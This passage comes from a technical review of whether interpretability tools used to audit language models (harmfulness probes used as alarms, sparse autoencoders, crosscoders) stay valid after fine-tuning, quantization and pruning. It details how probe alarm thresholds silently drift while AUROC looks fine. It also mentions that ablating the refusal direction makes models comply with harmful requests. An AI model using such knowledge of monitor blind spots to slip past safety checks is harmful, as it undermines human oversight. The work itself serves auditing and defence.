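Whether the signal is lost can also depend on where the probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether post-training changes how well probes can read a text's authorship from the activations of six model families. Over the text itself, the probes worked about as well after post-training as before. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, probes that the researchers trained and tested on the same version still worked, but in four of the six families, on at least one set of texts, they worked less well after post-training. Refitting had already corrected for drift, so this was a partial loss of the information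 at that position, although the earlier positions still held it.

Reinforcement learning may harm the signal more than supervised tuning does. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* describes one run on code in which refitting the probe recovered only about half of what the frozen probe had lost.

### When the ranking survives and the alarm does not

Using a probe as an alarm requires more than a good ranking, so Shire and Kim (November 2026) measured performance at the alarm threshold.

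They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, averaging activations over each prompt's tokens at the layer that worked best on the old model. They then froze each probe's threshold at the point where it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They tested all 16 public updates on one set of prompts and two of them on a second set, which gives 18 combinations of update and prompt set.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cells, fell to less than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. The AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058. A selection shows how little the two measures have to do with each other:

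| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

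The Mistral base model is the worst case, with its false-alarm rate rising from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.) In all ten cells where false alarms at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts. The operator gets a more sensitive alarm than intended, and users have more of their harmless prompts flagged. In Shire and Kim's test on XSTest's safe prompts, the share flagged by the Mistral probe at one middle layer rose from 5% to 48%.

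After the update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, by contrast, the probe caught half as many harmful prompts, although it still ranked them above harmless ones almost as well. Its AUROC fell by only 0.004, so an operator who looked only at that number could have missed the problem. This was the only such case among the 18, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

Checks based on AUROC miss nearly all of these changes in the false-positive rate. Across all layers of the updates that started from base models, Duan's criteria for a large drop or an unusable probe flagged 2% of the cells in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved. Duan's benchmark also hints at the problem, since the high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC but caught a median of 12 percentage points fewer positives at a 1% false-positive rate.

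### Why a small shift causes many false alarms

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a standard normal distribution, and the threshold is set at 2.33 so that the probe flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the probe will flag any harmless prompt whose old score was above 2.33 − 1.3 = 1.03. That is 15% of harmless prompts, which is almost exactly the Mistral result.

A much smaller rise in scores, 0.27 standard deviations, is enough to double the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%. Doubling it from 5% to 10% takes a rise of 0.36, so a strict threshold is somewhat more sensitive to the same shift. The measurements show the same pattern, with the rate doubling in ten of the 18 cells at a 1% target and in five at a 5% target.

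Real updates also change how widely the scores spread. Shire and Kim capture both effects with what they call a two-moment model, the moments being the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores. Let these be $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ before the update and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it. The model takes each old score $s$ and replaces it with

$$\tilde{s} = \mu_1 + (s - \mu_0)\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}.$$

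This gives the distribution its new centre and width but keeps its shape. The share of $\tilde{s}$ at or above the old threshold is the false-positive rate that the changes in centre and width alone would produce.

Suppose the mean of the standard normal scores in the earlier example rises by 0.5 and their standard deviation grows by 40%. The shift alone would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone would raise it to 4.8%. Together they put the threshold (2.33 − 0.5)/1.4 = 1.31 standard deviations above the new mean, so the probe flags almost 10% of harmless prompts.

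Shire and Kim registered their predictions for the second half of the study before they had any of its scores. The two-moment model came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 57 of 63 cells, compared with 46 for a model that used the shift alone. Many of those cells had hardly changed, so they were easy to get right. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model was that close in 17 and the shift-only model in 9. So most of the damage to a threshold comes from changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores. The two-moment model can't forecast this damage, because an auditor learns the new mean and spread only by running prompts through the fine-tuned model.

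### How much of this is due to fine-tuning?

Some of the smaller increases may be noise. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a 1% threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, and a different sample could move it. Shire and Kim compared each miss with the old model's existing sampling error. On their main set of prompts, only Mistral and Gemma-2 stood out from that error at the 1% target, among the seven updates that began with a base model. At 5%, where the threshold depends on more prompts, six of the seven did.

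The design also can't separate the effect of training from the effect of prompt format. Thresholds failed in eight of the nine cells that began with a base model, but in only three of the nine in the other group, most of which updated a model that already followed instructions. The first round of instruction tuning may do most of the harm, but prompt format could also explain the difference. In the base-model group, both versions received plain text rather than the chat format meant for instruction-tuned models. In the other group, the instruction-tuned models received prompts in their own format. Several releases also changed settings that control how the model handles word position, including the Mistral update that made the probe too permissive.

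To control what went into an update, Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters themselves on Mistral-7B v0.1, using either Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions, or PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times its target with the safety data. For both datasets, the damage was larger after 25 steps than after longer training, so a developer can't assume that a brief fine-tune is harmless to a probe.

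The direction of the shift in activations helps to explain the difference. After 25 steps, the safety adapter had moved the average harmless activation by about 51 units and the Alpaca adapter by about 29, where a unit is one standard deviation of an activation coordinate. Both shifts were almost perpendicular to the probe's direction, and the perpendicular part of a shift doesn't affect the probe's score. The cosine between the shift and the probe's direction was 0.041 for the safety adapter and −0.0013 for Alpaca, so the average activation moved about +2.1 and −0.04 units along the probe's direction. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training pushes harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. They call this an interpretation, and each adapter came from a single training run.

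### Where the probe reads

Duan found frequent large drops in AUROC, while Shire and Kim found almost none, even with adapters of the same rank. The adapters that Shire and Kim trained themselves lowered AUROC by a median of about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's benchmark. The amount of training probably doesn't explain the difference, since the public releases that Shire and Kim studied involved far more training than a small adapter does. The prompts are not an obvious explanation either, because both studies used WildGuardMix for some of their harmfulness probes.

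The choice of layer accounts for some of the gap. Duan read six fixed layers, good and bad, while Shire and Kim's main results use the layer that was best before the update. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106, but for eight of ten combinations of update and dataset, it fell by less than 0.05 even at the worst layer.

The position each probe reads may better explain the difference in results. Duan's probes read the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, which normally comes after the user's text. Shire and Kim averaged over the prompt, and Tsatsos, who also found that frozen probes kept their AUROC, averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text. *Represented but misread* found that post-training left positions in the text nearly unchanged but altered those after it. Duan's probes on the model's responses, which also come after the user's text, fit this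 pattern: in the 12 cells where Duan tested them, they lost 0.082 of AUROC, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

Shire and Kim's data provide a partial test. They repeated the chat-format part of their study with probes that read only the last position. From OLMo-2's base model to its supervised version, the AUROC fell by 0.048 with these probes, whereas it had risen by 0.003 with averaging. The thresholds also behaved differently. After the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the averaged probe flagged more than twice as many harmless prompts as before, while the last-position probe flagged at most half as many. Shire and Kim also chose a new layer and regularization strength for each probe in this repeat, so position may not be the only cause. Still, two auditors who froze their probes on the same model could reach opposite conclusions about the same update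 if their probes read different tokens.

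## Instruction tuning: do feature dictionaries from the base model still apply?

Replacing an outdated feature dictionary takes far more training than replacing an outdated probe. In one of the experiments below, training an SAE for a single layer of Mistral-7B took 800 million tokens of text, and an auditor may want one for every layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes Google's collection for Gemma 3, which covers every layer and sublayer of five models.

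Auditors can avoid most of this work by applying an SAE already trained on the base model to the chat model, the version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Researchers do this routinely. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) and *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) both apply base-model SAEs to chat versions of Gemma 2. Others now build tools for chat models directly. He and colleagues trained their dictionaries on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models because these are closer to what companies deploy, and Google DeepMind (2025) announced tools aimed at the chat versions of Gemma 3.

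### Splicing an old dictionary into a new model

To test whether an old dictionary fits, researchers splice its reconstruction into the running chat model in place of the activation. They then compare three values of the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token: with the model untouched, with the reconstruction in place, and with the activation set to zero. The loss recovered is

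$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran this test on three chat models in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. For Mistral-7B, the loss was 1.70 with the model untouched, 10.37 with the activations replaced by zeros, and 1.80 with them replaced by the base model's SAE reconstructions. The SAE therefore recovered 8.57 of the 8.67 increase in loss, or 98.85%. The researchers also measured how much of the activation variance each SAE explained.

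| Chat model | SAE trained on | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | base model | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | chat model | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | base model | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | chat model | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | base model | 25.32% | −1,499% |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat model | 99.40% | 79.1% |

On Mistral, the old dictionary did almost as well as the new one. On Qwen, which dictionary is better depends on the measure, perhaps because some of the variance that the old one missed has little effect on the next token.

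On the Gemma v1 chat model, the base model's dictionary had a squared error about 16 times the variance, far worse than guessing the average activation for every token. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the base and chat models' weights. A dictionary trained on the chat model worked very well, so the chat model was still readable. The base model's dictionary was out of date, like most of the probes in the previous section.

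These figures leave out the tokens with the largest activations, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks. Those tokens make up less than 1% of the total, but when Kissane and colleagues included them, the variance explained by the base SAE on Mistral fell to 32.2%. Training that SAE further on only 5 million tokens from the chat model raised the figure to 65.4%. The researchers did not check whether its features were still easy to interpret after this training.

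Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the SAE fixed and instead trained a LoRA adapter to fit the model to it. This removed 30% to 55% of the extra loss from inserting the SAE. It is less useful for an audit than adapting the SAE to the model, because the auditor then inspects a modified model that nobody else uses.

### The deepest layers

Kissane and colleagues tested only middle layers. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs at six layers of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text over many passes instead of writing from left to right. At layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, SAEs from the base model and from the instruction-tuned model performed almost identically on the tuned model. At layer 27, the deepest, the base SAE increased the loss more than the tuned model's SAE did, and the gap was much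 larger when the test text was the tuned model's own answers to instructions.

The same problem may occur in an ordinary model, though the evidence is weaker. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on the base model explained only 50% of the variance at the last block of the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B. Without the base model's figure for that layer, we can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from instruction tuning. Intervening on the SAE's features still flipped the outcome in all 30 test cases, so a dictionary that reconstructs activations poorly can still contain some features that work for interventions.

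### What the averages miss

The opposite case, a dictionary with excellent averages that lacks the feature an auditor needs, is more dangerous because the standard test doesn't reveal it. Part of the problem is that the test compares the SAE with replacing the model's activations with zeros, which Kissane and colleagues call "very unrealistic". When Mistral's chat model predicted its own answers, its loss was 0.16. The base SAE tripled this to 0.49, yet its loss recovered was 97.42%, because zeros raised the loss to 12.92. Chen and colleagues cite a similar result for GPT-4, where inserting an SAE raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

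Averaging over tokens also hides rare failures. Suppose a safety-relevant feature is active on one token in 10,000, and a dictionary without it adds 5 to the loss on each of those tokens, a huge error. The average loss rises by only 0.0005. For Mistral, where replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss by 8.67, the loss recovered falls by less than 0.01 percentage points. The base and chat dictionaries differed by 0.16 points, so this failure would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

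Refusal is a concrete test case for a feature dictionary. Researchers find the refusal direction by taking a chat model's average activation just before it responds to harmful requests and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, so a good dictionary should capture it.

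*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) compared base-model SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with copies trained further on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with many chat models. On web text, the share of loss recovered differed by at most two percentage points at each of five layers. But the base SAE's reconstruction of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true direction, compared with 0.98 for the chat SAE's. Even after the best rescaling, the base SAE's reconstruction misses 26% (1 − 0.86²) of the direction's squared length, and the chat SAE's misses 4%.

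This gap may not be due to the base model alone, because the SAEs also differed in their training text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), a follow-up from Kissane's group, separated the two factors on Qwen1.5-0.5B. An SAE trained on the base model's activations over conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations over web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model.

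In the same experiment, two SAEs with similar average scores differed greatly in how well they captured refusal. On conversations, the chat model's SAE trained on web text recovered 95.07% of the loss, and its SAE trained on conversations recovered 96.18%. Yet it took more than 32 features from the web-text SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single feature from the conversation SAE. That single feature fired mainly at the end of harmful requests, while the web-text SAE's closest match seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, on words such as "bomb". Harmful requests are rare in web text, so using one of about 32,000 features to represent them would do little to reduce the SAE's training loss. The experiment covered one small model, with one SAE for each combination of model version and training text, but it suggests that an auditor should check what text a dictionary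 was trained on before checking which version of the model it was trained on.

### Old features that fire in new places

Even a dictionary that contains the right features can mislead an auditor if those features fire on different inputs after instruction tuning. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that instruction tuning mostly changes which inputs the features fire on. They trained SAEs on the base versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each. Moving from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. The Qwen models barely changed, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

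They then gave both versions of each model the same text and picked out the roughly 13% to 17% of tokens on which the two activations differed most (cosine similarity below 0.9). The old SAE still captured much of the change, with a squared error 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, but many of the active features were different. Of all the features active in either version, the share active in both was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each SAE activates 100 features per token, so about 18 to 67 of the base model's 100 were still active in the chat model. The overlap is probably higher on less affected tokens.

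An auditor who labels a feature from the text that activates it in the base model may have the wrong label for the chat model. Galichin and colleagues found this with refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They listed the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in each version, and only five appeared on both lists. They then used each list to build an approximate refusal direction. The direction from the chat model's list had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true one, and removing it cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. The direction from the base model's list had a cosine similarity of 0.34, and removing it left about 70% of responses safe. Some of this difference may come from prompt format, since only the chat model received its chat template.

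Galichin and colleagues reached a cosine of 0.51 with only 64 features, while Yeo and colleagues reached 0.86 with every feature in the dictionary. Together the results suggest that the base dictionary contains most of the refusal direction but spreads it over many features, so an auditor can't recover it from a short list of features.

### One dictionary for two models

To find what instruction tuning added, an auditor could train one SAE on each version and look for features without a match. This works badly because SAEs vary so much with the random seed: *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports an overlap of only 30% in one case. A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning a single dictionary for both models. For each input it computes one list of feature values $f_j$, then reconstructs the two activations with separate directions:

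$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

If a feature matters only to the chat model, its base direction should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

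A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature, and a value above 0.9 marks it as chat-only. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that the sparsity penalty can make a feature look chat-only even when the base model also has the concept. The usual penalty, $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$, causes this error in two ways.

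In *complete shrinkage*, the base model has a weaker version of the concept, but the penalty shrinks the crosscoder's base-model vector for it to zero. Suppose the feature value is 1, the penalty's weight is 0.4, and a model contains the concept at strength $a$. Training sets the length $d$ of that model's vector to minimise $(a-d)^2 + 0.4d$, which gives $d = a - 0.2$, or zero if $a$ is below 0.2. A concept with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets lengths of 0.8 and 0, so it appears to be entirely new in the chat model.

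In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder stores one shared concept as two features, one for each model. A shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate features, each with a direction of length 1 for one model and 0 for the other, also have a total penalty of 2, so the penalty does not favor the shared version.

To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each supposedly chat-only feature's chat direction was present in the base model's activations, relative to the chat model's. In a crosscoder for Gemma-2-2B, the usual penalty produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed this test. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed budget of active features. Storing a concept twice then uses two places in the budget instead of one, and no penalty pushes weak directions to zero.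 Most of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test.

Many of these features had clear meanings, such as a user stating something false, a question about the model's own emotions, or a particular reason for refusing. About 40% fired mainly on the template markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Ordinary web text has no such markers, so a splice test on web text, like Kissane's main one, doesn't cover the token positions where much of the chat behaviour is concentrated.

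Even a genuine chat-only feature may not be a new concept. The crosscoder uses one value $f_j$ for both models, so if instruction tuning makes an old feature fire on new inputs, the base model's activations on those inputs contain nothing for the feature to reconstruct, and it looks chat-only. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this from a concept learned during tuning, so their results don't contradict Galichin's. In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) instead trained an SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. They report early success in finding features behind specific changes in behaviour.

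Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the change in behaviour their dictionary captured. The crosscoder splits each activation into a reconstruction and a leftover error. They took the base model's activations, replaced their reconstruction with the chat model's, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. This closed 78% of the gap to the chat model's normal output over the opening tokens of a response, and 59% over the whole response. Swapping in only the chat model's error closed much less of the gap on the opening tokens but slightly more over the whole response. An auditor who read every feature in this crosscoder would still miss much of what instruction tuning changed in longer answers.

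## Quantization and pruning: does unchanged behaviour mean unchanged features?

Unlike fine-tuning, compression is meant to leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Two studies that Duan published in June 2026 seem to conflict on how much it changes the model's internals. In one, about half of Gemma-2-2B's active dictionary features stopped closely following their old pattern when the weights were reduced to 6 bits. In the other, probes rarely got much worse, even on models with 4-bit weights.

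### How rounding and pruning alter the weights

The simplest form of quantization is round-to-nearest. Each row of a weight matrix produces one output and has its own step size,

$$s = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{b-1}-1},$$

where $b$ is the number of bits. Every weight in the row moves to the nearest multiple of $s$. Suppose a row contains the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.14 and 0.04. At 4 bits the denominator is 7 and the step is 0.1, so the weights become 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. If all four inputs equal 1, the output falls from 0.56 to 0.50. At 8 bits the denominator is 127, the step is about 0.0055, and the output is 0.557.

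Removing one bit roughly doubles the step. Duan measured an average relative weight error in Gemma-2-2B of 1.2% at 8 bits, 4.9% at 6 bits and 21% at 4 bits. One large weight also makes the rounding coarser for its whole row. If the first weight in the example were 2.1, the 4-bit step would be 0.3, and both 0.14 and 0.04 would become zero.

Pruning methods differ in which weights they set to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest. Wanda, a widely used alternative, also considers how strong a weight's input usually is. It runs a small sample of text through the model and scores each weight by

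$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|,$$

where $\|X_j\|$ is the overall size of input $j$ across the sample. Suppose the four inputs in the example have sizes 1, 1, 5 and 2, and the developer wants to remove half the weights. Magnitude pruning removes 0.14 and 0.04. The Wanda scores are 0.70, 0.32, 0.70 and 0.08, so Wanda keeps 0.14, which acts on a strong input, and removes −0.32 and 0.04. Neither method retrains the model.

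### Feature survival under rounding

For the feature study, Duan applied round-to-nearest to Gemma-2-2B and to Pythia-70M, a tiny research model. The survival test described earlier, with a fixed SAE and a correlation cutoff of 0.9, covered 5,688 active features at one layer of Pythia and 7,144 at one layer of Gemma.

| Bits | Pythia-70M, features surviving | Pythia-70M, change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B, features surviving | Gemma-2-2B, change in perplexity |
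|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371% | 12.4% | +46% |

Almost every feature survived at 8 bits. As precision dropped further, most failures were partial at first. At 6 bits, 48.7% of Gemma's features had a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9, and none fell below 0.5. More than half fell below 0.5 only at 4 bits.

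The share of features that survives depends heavily on the cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, it is 80% with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% with 0.95. It also depends on the layer. Duan repeated the Pythia test two layers earlier and presents the result as confirmation, but 99.95% of the features there survived at 6 bits, compared with 62.4% at the main layer. An auditor who checked only the earlier layer would therefore have found almost no damage. Rounding errors may build up from layer to layer, but two layers of one small model are too few to show this.

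Weak features failed first. Duan sorted the features into quarters by their peak activation in the original model. At 6 bits, 5% of the weakest quarter survived in Gemma and 92% of the strongest. In Pythia the figures were 13% and 96%. A simple noise model gives much the same pattern. Suppose rounding adds random error to a feature's values, and the error's standard deviation is a fraction $q$ of the feature's own. The correlation between the old and new values is then

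$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+q^2}}.$$

At $q = 0.48$ the correlation is 0.9, and the feature barely passes. The same error gives a correlation of 0.97 for a feature twice as strong and 0.72 for one half as strong. An auditor can therefore estimate which features are at risk before anyone compresses the model. Duan's predictor, which used only statistics from the original model, separated features that survived from those that failed with an AUROC of 0.92 on Pythia and 0.97 on Gemma.

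### The 7-bit case

The erosion argument relies heavily on the 7-bit row for Gemma, where perplexity improved although features degraded. Duan found that perplexity improved by 6% to 7% on each of five random samples of the text, so the improvement isn't a sampling accident. Duan suggests that mild rounding acts as regularization, but did not test this.

The small gain from rounding is weak evidence that it made Gemma a better model, because the baseline was so poor. The unrounded Gemma had a perplexity of 459, while Pythia, about 30 times smaller, had 68. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the two models divide text into tokens differently, but a larger and newer model shouldn't do so much worse. Duan split the text for Gemma into blocks of 256 tokens, each without any earlier context. With windows of up to 2,048 tokens, the perplexity was 46, which is still high, and both 7-bit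 and 6-bit rounding lowered it.

The broader argument doesn't depend on that gain. At 7 bits, Pythia's perplexity rose by only 2.3%, which many developers would accept, but 13.7% of its features did not survive.

A model's outputs can change while its perplexity stays steady, because perplexity averages over tokens and better predictions in some places can offset worse ones elsewhere. At 7 bits, Gemma's logits (the scores it gives to possible next tokens) moved by 0.58 on average, nearly twice as far as at 8 bits. Some of the features that appear to change while behaviour stays the same may therefore belong to behaviour that did change, but without affecting the average.

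### Probes and neurons in quantized models

Duan's probe benchmark (described in the section on fine-tuning) used quantization methods that companies deploy. An 8-bit method and the 4-bit format NF4 were available for both models, while GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8 were available only for Qwen2.5-7B. GPTQ estimates how errors in the weights affect a layer's output and rounds accordingly, AWQ uses activations to find the weights that most need protection, and W8A8 rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits.

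| Method | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Cells with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% |

Duan found large drops in 1.9% of the 840 cells and no unusable probes. The damage was small at every depth tested. NF4 alone did little damage, so the much greater damage under QLoRA must come mainly from the training that follows the rounding. The benchmark's figures for detection at a fixed false-positive rate combine quantization with fine-tuning, so they don't show whether an alarm threshold remains accurate on a quantized model.

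A likely reason for the good results is that quantization barely rotates the directions that probes read. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) studied steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They used the same pairs of texts to extract each vector separately from the original and quantized versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cosine similarity between the original and quantized versions of a vector was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 under NF4. By the cosine rule for frozen probes, even a similarity of 0.945 would lower an AUROC of 0.95 only to 0.94.

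Quantization can reduce a model's performance even when its steering directions stay stable. In the same experiments, NF4 cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 54.5% to 36.5% without any steering. A developer would notice that loss on an ordinary benchmark, but an auditor who compared only steering vectors would miss it.

*One Vector or Many?* (2026) tested a more elaborate steering method, which learns from data how far to push different activations. Refitting it on an 8-bit model changed the average push by 2–3%, no more than refitting it on the original model did. Refitting it on an NF4 model changed the push two to four times as much as refitting it on the original. Even so, one version of the method removed 88–92% of the toxicity at a high steering strength, whether it was fitted on the original model or the quantized one.

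The neuron counts in Singh and Sajjad are less reassuring. Besides dead neurons, they counted salient ones, which contribute strongly to the model's answers on a set of yes-or-no questions. At 4 bits, the salient count in Mistral-7B fell from 1,487 to 1,113, and in the first of the three layers examined it fell from 513 to 142. In Phi-2, a smaller Microsoft model, the count rose from 966 to 1,104. Phi-2 also had fewer pairs of highly correlated neurons after quantization, and the drop was slightly larger at 8 bits than at 4, so coarser rounding doesn't always produce a larger change.

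On average, the models' confidence matched their accuracy about as well as before quantization. Quantization usually lowered accuracy by 1–4%, but the drop was 14% for 4-bit Llama-2-7B on detecting toxic comments and 17% for 8-bit Phi-2 on classifying film reviews.

### Why probes hold up when features do not

In both of Duan's studies, rounding to 8 bits did little harm. The results conflict at 4 bits, where only about an eighth of Gemma's features survived but probes worked almost as well as before rounding.

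Part of the explanation is that a probe pools many weak signals, while the survival test scores each feature separately. Suppose 25 features each separate harmful from harmless prompts by 0.6 standard deviations and otherwise vary independently. Each feature alone would give an AUROC of 0.66. A probe that sums them has 25 times the separation but only five times the spread, so the classes are 3 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is 0.983. If rounding then adds just enough independent error to every feature to lower each correlation to 0.9, all 25 features are on the verge of failing the survival test, but the probe's AUROC falls only to 0.971. The drop would reach Duan's 0.05 mark only if every correlation fell to about 0.7.

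Pooling helps here because the errors are independent and partly cancel. It would not help if rounding pushed all 25 features in the same direction. Bhandari and Wade found high cosine similarities, which make such a push less likely, at least for the properties they steered.

The rounding also differed. In the feature study, Duan simulated plain round-to-nearest with one step size per row, which raised perplexity by 46% in Gemma and 371% in Pythia at 4 bits. Few developers would deploy either quantized model. GPTQ, AWQ and NF4 exist largely to avoid such losses, and they may protect features too. Duan says the survival figures might not apply to deployed quantizers, so the 12.4% for Gemma at 4 bits isn't an estimate of what an auditor would find in a commercially compressed model.

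Either pooling or gentler rounding is enough on its own to explain much of the gap, and separating the two explanations would require running both measurements on the same quantized model. Either way, an auditor has more reason to trust an old probe for a broad property than an old label on an individual weak feature.

### Damage that the rest of the network hides

Behaviour can also stay steady because other components make up for a damaged one. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured this on the name task used in circuit research. Models find the name with a few retrieval heads, components that look back through the text for the answer and raise its score. Rounding the weights of ten such heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits cut their combined contribution to the model's preference for the right name by 1.70 logits. The preference itself fell by only 0.54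 logits because the rest of the network made up for about two thirds of the loss.

Some of this repair came from copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a name that the model is already about to predict. When the retrieval signal is weaker, they lower it less. Other components increased their support for the right name. An auditor who judged the retrieval heads by the model's answers would have greatly underestimated the damage, and a circuit diagram drawn from the original model would overstate those heads' contribution.

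Gupta and colleagues found that larger models compensated less for disabled retrieval heads. They switched off these heads in six Pythia models until the direct loss was 0.5 logits in each. Other components offset all of the loss in the 410M model, but about 0.38 logits still reached the output in the 12B model. Copy suppression equalled about 25% of the preference for the right name in the 410M model and 5% in the 12B model, so the larger model had less suppression to release.

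The quantized heads had deliberately poor calibration, and the researchers studied only one circuit, so the exact shares won't carry over to deployed models. But the pattern matters for these feature studies, which all used models of about 2 billion parameters or fewer. If the pattern holds more widely, behaviour reveals least about internal damage in small models, and unchanged answers from a large compressed model are somewhat better evidence that its internals are intact.

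### What pruning does to features

Rounding and pruning harm many of the same features. Duan removed the smallest 16% to 18% of weights, which raised perplexity by about as much as 6-bit rounding did. Of the features that did not survive at least one method, 86% in Pythia and 79% in Gemma survived neither. Duan also ranked all active features by how much each method damaged them, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. Vulnerability thus seems to depend more on the feature than on the compression method, although pruning did more damage overall in Gemma.

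The largest study of pruning is *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, March 2026). Unlike Duan, Borobia et al. trained new dictionaries on the original and pruned versions of three small models. Two features matched if each was the other's closest counterpart and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Model | Weights removed | Method | Perplexity, before → after | Features matched |
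|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | Wanda | 17.7 → 53.1 | 71% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | Magnitude | 17.7 → 2,583 | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | Wanda | 410 → 489 | 79% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | Magnitude | 410 → 2,359 | 21% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | Wanda | 64 → 822 | 67% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | Magnitude | 64 → 333 | 52% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 60% | Wanda | 64 → 110,751 | 17% |

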